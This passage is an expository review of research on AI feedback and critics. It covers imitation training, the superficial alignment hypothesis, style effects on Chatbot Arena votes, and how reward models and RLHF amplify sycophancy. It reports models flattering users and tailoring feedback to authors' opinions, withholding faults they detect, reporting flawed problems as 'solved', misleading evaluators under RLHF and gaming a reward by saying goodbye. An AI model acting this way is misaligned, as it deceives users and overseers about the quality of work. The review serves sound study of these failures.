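Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation taught content when the examples closely covered the task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of one set of factual questions. A model trained on those examples improved sharply on that set and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. For AI critics, this suggests that thousands of critiques of one kind of work may teach more than a broad collection that ranges from poems to grant proposals.

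Two studies of reasoning models found both outcomes again. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that small models trained on the long written reasoning of larger ones can copy its patterns mechanically, repeating and second-guessing themselves without ever reaching an answer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning picked up R1's logical connectives and human-sounding phrases, and argues that this style probably helps the model reason.

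Some stock phrases can lead a critic to content. A critic that has learned to write "The two groups differ in" has to complete the sentence, and may look for a difference as a result. A phrase like "Thank you for sharing" doesn't prompt any particular observation.

### Does fine-tuning teach anything but style?

These findings are part of a wider dispute over the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after showing that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls a version of it the dominant view. If the hypothesis is right, training on critiques can only bring out an ability to find faults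 that the model already has.

In the best-known challenge, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Accuracy on maths, programming and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more data. It followed a power law, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case.

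They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers to the maths and multi-step questions by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 maths examples and 2,700 multi-step examples. Someone who glanced at the answers after 100 examples might have missed that the reasoning could still improve.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou's 1,000 chat examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The chat-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the chat-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy's 0.24% of the time. On multi-step questions the judge favoured the more accurate copy, by 57% to 20%, so it didn't always prefer the conversational style. But the maths result suggests that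 checking a critic by asking another model which critique reads better can mislead.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the improvement is style. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the next word. Chen and colleagues adjusted only this final layer of Llama 2 to imitate the finished chat model. The adjusted model could produce different words, but its earlier layers still processed the question in the same way.

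This restyling alone recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness, and all of its gains on two tests of harmful output. In one maths problem, the restyled model copied the chat model's orderly layout and worked out each cost correctly, but then added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894. The chat model got the correct total, \$694.

Chen and colleagues found the largest differences between the original and finished models in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and restyling removed nearly all of the difference there. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) also reports that later training sharply narrows a model's choices at the start of an answer. In critique B, those early words are the thanks and praise.

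The latest contribution changes the terms of the dispute. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides had been using "knowledge" and "superficial" in different senses. They measure instead how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

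$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the required score, $\theta$ is the trained model, and $P$ is any program that can use the model. $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that reaches that score. The program may contain training examples, adjustments to the model or just a prompt, so $C$ puts all these methods on one scale. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once the pretrained model is available.

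The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought little further improvement.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, but their definition allows for the earlier challenges. They accept the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, because a higher $\delta$ may need far more information. They are less accepting of Chen and colleagues' test, which counts knowledge as superficial only when adjusting the final layer can reach it. They see no reason for that restriction, and adjusting the final layer turned out to be an inefficient way to get a mediocre score.

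So a small amount of training can bring out real ability, and "style only" is too strong. The experiments covered maths, translation and following instructions, where a computer can score the answers. They don't show how much information a model needs to name the worst fault in an essay. No program can help if that fault depends on a test paper the model never saw.

### A critic that learned from bare criticism

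Copying human critiques had already worked in 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied summaries that answer a question about a passage. They collected more than 6,000 questions on over 2,000 passages and had people write down what was wrong with models' answers. They then trained models on tens of thousands of human-written examples, including critiques, corrections and judgements, using imitation alone, without reinforcement learning.

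To test the result, the researchers asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some people worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They reported at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

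To check whether people were just accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues also ran a planted-error test. Some writers planted a subtle flaw in a summary and recorded what it was. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for people with the model's help. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so people with help found more flaws without a noticeably higher rate of false alarms.

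Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and many pointed out something the summary had left out, though people also found more flaws that were major or critical. Human critiques remained substantially more helpful than the model's. The experiment also measured a person and a model together, so one good critique out of eight was enough to help if the person recognized it, whereas an author who receives a single critique has no others to choose from.

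Still, these models learned substance by copying, and the details of their training suggest why. In one example, a king in a story turns out to be a character in the game *Minecraft*. The summary called the setting a medieval kingdom, and the human critique read, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Six of its eleven words depend on this particular summary, compared with 20 in 100 in the worked example above. The passage, which names "Minecraft Steve", was part of the input, so the model could find everything the critic knew. All the examples came from one narrow task, and Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation worked on narrow tasks. But Saunders and colleagues didn't train a second model on polite versions of the same critiques, so we can only guess how much each of these conditions contributed.

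The researchers looked for flaws that the model could detect but failed to state. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the answer for which the model was less likely to say "yes, this has a flaw". In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the yes-or-no judgement picks better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect something that its critiques leave out.

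For summaries, the yes-or-no judgement picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for all five model sizes. The judgement also did better on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to find true and false values that satisfy a formula. The critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques, and that the size of the gap depends on the task.

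Part of the gap may have a less dramatic explanation. A model might recognize the style of a careless summary writer and give a high probability of a flaw without having located one, like a teacher who expects problems from a certain student before reading the report. It would then have nothing specific to disclose. The person checking the critiques has the opposite effect, narrowing the gap by throwing out weak, misleading criticisms. The gap is therefore an imperfect measure of silence about known faults, though it does show that a model can detect trouble without explaining it.

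Current models sometimes do the reverse, identifying a flaw without rejecting the work that contains it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models engineering problems with planted violations of physical limits. Three of the models rejected at least 69 of 70 flawed problems. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and a Gemini model accepted many more, in 74 replies altogether. In 27 of those replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation but still reported the problem as "solved".

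*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which paired each flawed problem with a sound version, reports the same mismatch between explanation and verdict. The model's explanation contained the fault but its verdict didn't reflect it, whereas in Saunders's experiment the verdict contained more than the explanation. Neither 2026 study traces the mismatch to imitation, so they show only that it persisted in models newer than those of 2022.

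### When the human manner is the plainer one

Human comments were plainer than AI feedback in a programming course at the University of Auckland, unlike the human critiques discussed so far, which supplied the phrasing around the content. For *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, Pădurean, Phung and colleagues (2025) asked students to act as tutors and comment on 30 faulty programs, ten for each of three exercises. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 3.8B, on 1,903 of the comments, hoping to make the models sound more like fellow students.

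Before this training, and with a simple prompt, Llama's feedback averaged 256 words. One example opened by offering help, explained the bug correctly, made three unrelated suggestions, and then praised the code. The students' feedback averaged 46 words. After training, Llama's averaged 48 and Phi-3's averaged 68.

Accuracy also improved. Experts judged 57% of Llama's feedback correct before training and 87% after, while Phi-3 rose from 55% to 88%. Without training, a carefully written prompt raised the same models only to 72% and 80%, although it brought GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, to 97%. The trained models did better than the students they had copied, whose comments were correct 77% of the time in a sample of 300.

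Pădurean and colleagues suggest that the models had become more familiar with this kind of exercise, and that shorter feedback leaves less room for mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because cutting a stray suggestion near the end of a comment can change its rating from wrong to correct, even though the model is no better at diagnosing the bug.

The models also had little to discover, because their input included a failing test and a corrected version of the program, so they could find the bug by comparing the two versions. The students had seen a corrected version too, but essays seldom come with one. The evaluation also used the same 30 programs that the students had commented on, with about 63 comments for each, so the models may have learned some of those particular bugs.

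## What human raters reward in feedback

After imitation training, developers train the model further on preference data, so the result depends on which answers people pick. If people comparing critiques A and B of the tutoring report tend to pick B, training will favour thanks and encouragement over the harder test. Much of the evidence about what people pick comes from general chat and personal advice, so it is only indirect evidence about critiques.

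### Tone and votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking. A model could climb it by giving better answers, or just by giving longer or friendlier ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, proposed a regression that estimates the two effects separately:

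$$P(\text{left wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{left}}-\beta_{\text{right}}+\gamma_1z_1+\dots+\gamma_Sz_S\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $\beta_{\text{left}}$ and $\beta_{\text{right}}$ are the strengths of the two models.
- $z_1$ to $z_S$ are the differences between the two answers on $S$ features of style, such as length.
- $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_S$ measure how strongly each feature sways the vote.
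- $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance.

The regression finds the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that make the actual votes most probable. It can separate style from strength because the same model's answers vary in style. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes those extra wins to length and lowers its estimate of the model's strength. If two models are equally strong and a warmer tone adds 0.5 to the total, the warmer answer wins about 62% of the time, but those wins no longer count as evidence of better content in the ranking.

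Li and colleagues divide the difference between two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths. Critique B has 90 words and critique A has 25, which gives $65/115\approx0.57$, whereas answers of 520 and 500 words give only 0.02. They found that length was the dominant style feature, well ahead of headings, bold text and lists.

In 2025 Arena, the organisation behind the site, added emojis and tone to the regression. A Gemini model rated the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore how cheerful or grim the subject was. A positive tone had a strong effect on votes, even when the regression left out formatting. After the ranking was adjusted for style and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose.

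Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask for abuse, for example by writing "Roast me", and reward the model that obliges. If so, people can prefer harshness when they have asked for it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a frank critic.

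These data are observational. Arena didn't show voters the same answer in two tones, so warm answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways. Arena's definition of a negative tone also includes being "mildly critical", alongside being dismissive or frustrated. Critique A might therefore count as negative simply because it criticises, and we can't tell from a low win rate for negative answers whether voters disliked criticism or rudeness.

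### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the tone and the verdict of personal advice separately.

The researchers first compared how often 11 models and people endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one post, a person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human reply explained that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's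 intention to clean up "commendable".

Newer models show a similar tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave models released up to September 2026 the same 60 messages, each from a user leaning towards one side of a decision. On average, every model gave more considerations for the user's side than against it, with no trend over time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the endorsing model and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so they may not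 have felt they were choosing comfort over accuracy.

One of the experiments, with 804 people, also varied the style, making some replies warm, informal and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or willingness to return. The only detectable effect was a modest change in how much an endorsement increased trust in the model's integrity. The verdict therefore mattered much more to these readers than friendly phrasing, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Arena's win rates. Part of the difference may come from the method, since each participant read only one reply and couldn't compare two tones as Arena's voters do.

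If authors reacted the same way, they would rate a warm critique lower for naming the harder test and a cold one higher for calling the tutoring report excellent. Raters would then be rewarding missing or softened criticism more than tone. But authors may react differently, because someone who describes a quarrel has a stake in having been right and may want support, while someone who submits a report has asked what is wrong with it and can still fix it before anyone else sees it. The experiments also compared outright endorsement with outright disapproval, and most critiques fall in between.

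### Feedback that follows the author's opinion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether what users say about a piece of work changes the feedback AI assistants give on it. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again about the same text with an added statement such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. All five assistants tended to be more positive about work that users said they liked or had written, and more negative about work that users said they disliked.

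Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, once with the model's ordinary behaviour and once with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the added statement made the feedback more positive. A share of 50% would mean the statement made no difference.

| Added statement | Ordinary model | Told to put accuracy first |
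|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The behaviour that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 was therefore still present three years later. The instruction reduced the effect of liking the work by about two thirds, but barely reduced the effect of disliking it. An author who pretends to dislike their own report will probably get feedback that is harsher but also biased. The figures measure how often the feedback shifted and in which direction, but not how far it shifted or whether it left out any faults.

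Furtmann and Gerard (2026) got a very different result in *Beyond Sycophancy*, which tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic would approve flawed medical research methods. They wrote ten excerpts that each contained one major flaw, and ten matching excerpts with the flaw corrected. The models endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews, and users who claimed confidence or authority didn't get more endorsements.

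The more common mistake was demanding major revision of a sound excerpt, which Anthropic's models did in 14.5% of reviews and OpenAI's in 48.8%. A model that objects so readily will reject many flawed excerpts without necessarily having found the flaw. Still, these models plainly did not put pleasing the author above everything else. The requests were for a structured review with a verdict, and an open request for comments might have led the models to give more weight to the author's feelings.

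It's also unclear whether a model that follows the user's opinion is seeking approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. They tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, on factual questions accompanied by a wrong suggestion. The models followed the suggestion more often when it came from a source that seemed credible than when it came from the user. Telling the models that an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference.

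On this account, "I really like the argument" is weak evidence that the argument is good. The account fits "I wrote the argument" less well. That statement is no evidence of quality, yet it made GPT-5.4-mini's feedback more positive in 79.5% of comparisons. That effect looks more like the politeness people show when the author is listening.

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences to see whether human choices could have taught models to agree with users. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression much like Arena's then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not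 always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs when the user is mistaken, such as when an author thinks well of a bad report.

Raters may be only partly to blame, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The three benchmarks covered factual questions, opinions and personal advice, not feedback on work. Still, the result fits the evidence that models pick up much of their politeness from the text they copy.

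### The cost of checking a criticism

A rater comparing critiques A and B can see the thanks and encouragement at once. Checking critique A takes longer and requires some knowledge of research methods, because the rater has to open the report, find the two tests, work out that one was harder, and decide whether this undermines the conclusion. Critique B contains almost nothing false, and its main defect is an omission that can't be seen from B alone. A rater who sees both critiques can at least learn of the fault from A, but one who sees B beside another vague critique has to find it unaided.

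A small calculation shows how much checking it would take to protect critique A. Suppose that raters who check always choose A. Suppose also that raters who don't check choose B 64% of the time, borrowing Arena's figure for very positive answers against neutral ones. If a share $c$ of raters check, the chance that A wins is

$$P(\text{A wins})=c+0.36(1-c)$$

If 10% of raters check the report, the more substantive critique, A, wins 42% of its comparisons. For A to win half, about 22% of raters would have to check. The assumptions are rough, but a majority can prefer the emptier critique even though nobody who examined the report would.

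Crowd workers seem to judge text by what is easy to see. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by models, and another group to score the same texts for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the request lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is the maximum) than about factual errors (0.64). Hosking and colleagues point out that anyone can spot a refusal, whereas checking a fact takes effort.

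They then had models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowd workers' error marks with their own careful checks of a sample. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. The careful checks found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

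This bias should help critique A, which states its point plainly, and hurt critique B, which hedges everything. But it would help a false criticism stated confidently just as much. A critic trained on such judgements might learn to sound warm and certain without getting better at finding faults.

Raters can make these mistakes even when nobody is flattering them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to someone who believed one of them. One corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, while the other agreed with it persuasively. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They seem to have had trouble telling which reply was right. A wish to hear their own views confirmed is unlikely to be the main reason, because they were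 judging replies to someone else.

Training on approval can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports on small models trained on stand-ins for human approval. Approval from evaluators, who had three to ten minutes per answer, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely changed.

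If unchecked praise survives because checking is expensive, it should be most common where quality is hardest to establish. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, provide a partial test. They estimate how much praise a contribution deserves from its quality and from what one would expect of that person, so that a child and an engineer who solve the same sum don't deserve the same applause. Praise beyond that level counts as excess:

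$$X=\max(0,\;P-W)$$

Here $P$ is the praise the model gave and $W$ is the praise the contribution warranted. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry answers and 41.9% of those to moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its responses to moral reasoning.

The pattern could arise because raters can check a chemistry answer against a key but have no key for a moral argument. It could equally come from ordinary human writing, if people discuss moral questions more gently than sums. The measure also depends on judgements about which people differ. When two experienced schoolteachers labelled praise as excessive or not, their agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If teachers can't fully agree on how much praise is too much, the preference data used to train models will be inconsistent about it too.

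### Do people who ask for criticism want it?

Someone who asks for a review usually has a reason to want to know the faults, so they may reward criticism more than an Arena voter or a person describing a quarrel would. Studies of students and writing experts offer some support for this. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), computer science students often praised AI feedback for its clear structure and concrete next steps, but some complained about the content. "AI is vague because it wants to be neutral," one wrote, adding that it didn't help on critical points. Students interviewed for *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) also valued specific feedback they could act on.

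A pleasant tone doesn't guarantee a good rating from experts either. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), experts found the feedback from an AI writing tutor called Writor balanced and positive in tone, but rated it only "somewhat helpful" overall. Two thought some comments were too general, while three thought some were too specific, because writers can feel pressured to make a change when the comment is very precise. Adding detail therefore won't please every reader, even when the detail is right.

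People may become more demanding of AI feedback as they gain experience with it. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) analysed 2,988 cases where 283 Estonian students received AI feedback on an essay and then assessed it. The students found the feedback helpful more often than not. About a tenth thought it unhelpful, and such complaints became more common towards the end of the semester. The students may have learned to recognise generic advice, or they may have grown tired of the exercise.

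All these people were judging qualities they could see, such as vagueness or a lack of detail. A critique that makes five precise comments on style but misses the harder test would probably satisfy many of them. A researcher would have to include the missing criticism in some critiques and leave it out of others to find out whether authors value it.

Naveed and Fain came close to running such an experiment. They had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person got feedback from one of four versions of the same model and then revised. Those whose assistant put accuracy first added 14.7 words on average, compared with 6.7 for those with a mildly flattering assistant. When another model graded the emails, there was no detectable difference in final quality between the four groups. Simple emails may not contain enough serious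 faults for frank feedback to improve them noticeably more.

In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the same four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. They were also less satisfied with it, at 3.76 compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. These ratings may not apply to the email task, because people who resent a machine that disputes their politics may still welcome one that points out a missing order number.

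Even if authors value criticism, the people who supply preference data often aren't the authors. Unlike Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own requests, a paid rater judges a critique of a stranger's report. The rater has nothing to revise and never finds out whether the student who followed critique B submitted the report with the harder test still in it.

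## How reward models turn those preferences into training pressure

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. People can't supply that many scores, so developers use a reward model to predict the raters' choices. A rater who picks critique B after a glance at its tone can therefore influence the scores of critiques that no rater reads.

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

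$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, including the tutoring report, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two critiques, and $r$ is the score the reward model gives to each. The curve $\sigma$ is the same as in Arena's regression. A critique that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. As in that regression, training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

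Those records show which critique won but not why. If the winners tend to be warm, the reward model can predict the choices partly from warmth, whether or not the raters cared about it. The scores are also relative. Adding 10 points to the score of every critique of the tutoring report would leave the model's predicted probabilities unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean a critique found the harder test.

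Suppose a reward model has learned to score a critique as 1.0 times its substance plus 0.8 times its warmth plus 0.6 times its length. The weights are invented, and real reward models don't use such a simple sum, but the example shows how a critique with little substance can outscore a more substantive one.

| Critique | Substance | Warmth | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt and specific | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
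| B, warm and vague | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A with a friendly opening | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |

Critique B scores 0.6 higher than critique A, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 65% of the time. B wins even though substance has the largest of the three weights. If a developer removes the length term, B's score falls to 1.0 and the two critiques tie, although B still has only a fifth of A's substance.

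The friendly version of A scores higher than both, so this reward doesn't penalize substance. But a critic has to find a new fault in every report to earn the points for substance, while it can earn the points for warmth with the same thanks and encouragement every time. If it can't find the fault, it can raise its score only by being warmer.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when training pursues such a score. In the standard setup, the model gains from high scores but pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The ideal solution has a simple form, which real training only approximates:

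$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

$\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model's probability of writing critique $y$ before this training, and $\pi_\beta$ is its probability afterwards. $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Because the score is in an exponent, when one critique scores higher than another, each equal increase in $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the model writing the higher-scoring one by the same factor.

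Take a model that at first writes critiques A and B equally often and nothing else. With B's lead of 0.6, its share changes as follows:

| Training pressure $\beta$ | Share of critique B | Average substance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.24 |

Raters who preferred B in about two comparisons out of three have produced a model that writes it 19 times out of 20.

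Developers can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-$N$, the model writes $N$ critiques and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. In the same example, critique A is kept only if all $N$ attempts are A, so B's share is $1-0.5^N$, or 94% with four attempts. The size of B's lead makes no difference, so a lead of 0.01, which corresponds to raters preferring B 50.25% of the time, would also give 94%. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, so such a small lead would have less effect.

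Both methods only change how often the model writes things it could already write. If it starts out writing critique A almost every time, there is little of B to amplify, and Shapira and colleagues note that this partly protects a confident starting model. But if it never writes A because it can't detect the fault, no reward will make A more common.

Under light training, the direction of the change depends on which group of answers has the higher average score. Substantive answers can have the higher average even when raters usually prefer warm ones. Suppose nine warm critiques each beat critique A 60% of the time, and a tenth, which praises the unfair comparison, beats it only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of the nine scores about 0.41 more than A, and the tenth scores 4.60 less. The warm critiques therefore score 0.09 less than A on average, and very light training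 would make them slightly rarer.

Stronger training reverses this. Suppose the model starts by writing A half the time and splits the other half evenly among the ten warm critiques. At $\beta=1$, the warm critiques make up 57% of its output. The model has almost stopped writing the one that raters hated and writes more of the nine that usually win. A few outrageous examples in the preference data would teach a critic to avoid outrageous praise, but not ordinary vague praise.

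Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they applied best-of-$N$ to a different model's replies, increasing $N$ increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. A reward model that favours correction on most questions can therefore still make a model less honest on many others.

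They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the request judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If so, preference data would favor flattery more when writers rate critiques of their own reports than when strangers do, even though the writers have more to gain from criticism. The conjecture remains untested.

### When users' reactions become the reward

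Meta ran a real experiment similar to the invented example. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart emojis that people leave on replies from the company's chatbot. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on that prediction in the reward. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3.

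| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%, because Han and colleagues had made the hearts model depend little on length. Warmth can therefore increase without a preference for longer answers.

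The farewells show how a model can learn to get a sign of approval without doing what normally earns it. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye to users who had typed gibberish and showed no sign of leaving. An AI critic could learn to end with "Keep going!" for the same reason.

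Only about one reply in a thousand received these hearts, mostly in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they represent a small and emotional part of chatbot use. The helpfulness figures are also scores from another reward model. But the three versions were trained identically except for one weight, so the experiment gives unusually direct evidence that the weight caused the change in tone.

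The better-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

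The tests before release were misleading. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response. OpenAI had therefore used user approval both to help shape the model and as evidence that the model was good.

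The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

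OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal, so the cause is less certain than in Meta's case. The company said the model flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, but gave no figures on feedback about people's work. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the measurements looked good.

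### Which preferences reward models exaggerate

Hearts and thumbs are crude signals. Preference data from paid raters should be better, but a reward model can still exaggerate those raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing reward models with people on the same pairs of answers.

The researchers studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, then rewrite it to add more of the feature. Rewriting can also change other things, such as smoothing out awkward phrases. To cancel out these side effects, they had GPT-4o rewrite that version again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten answers. The method comes from *RATE* (2024).

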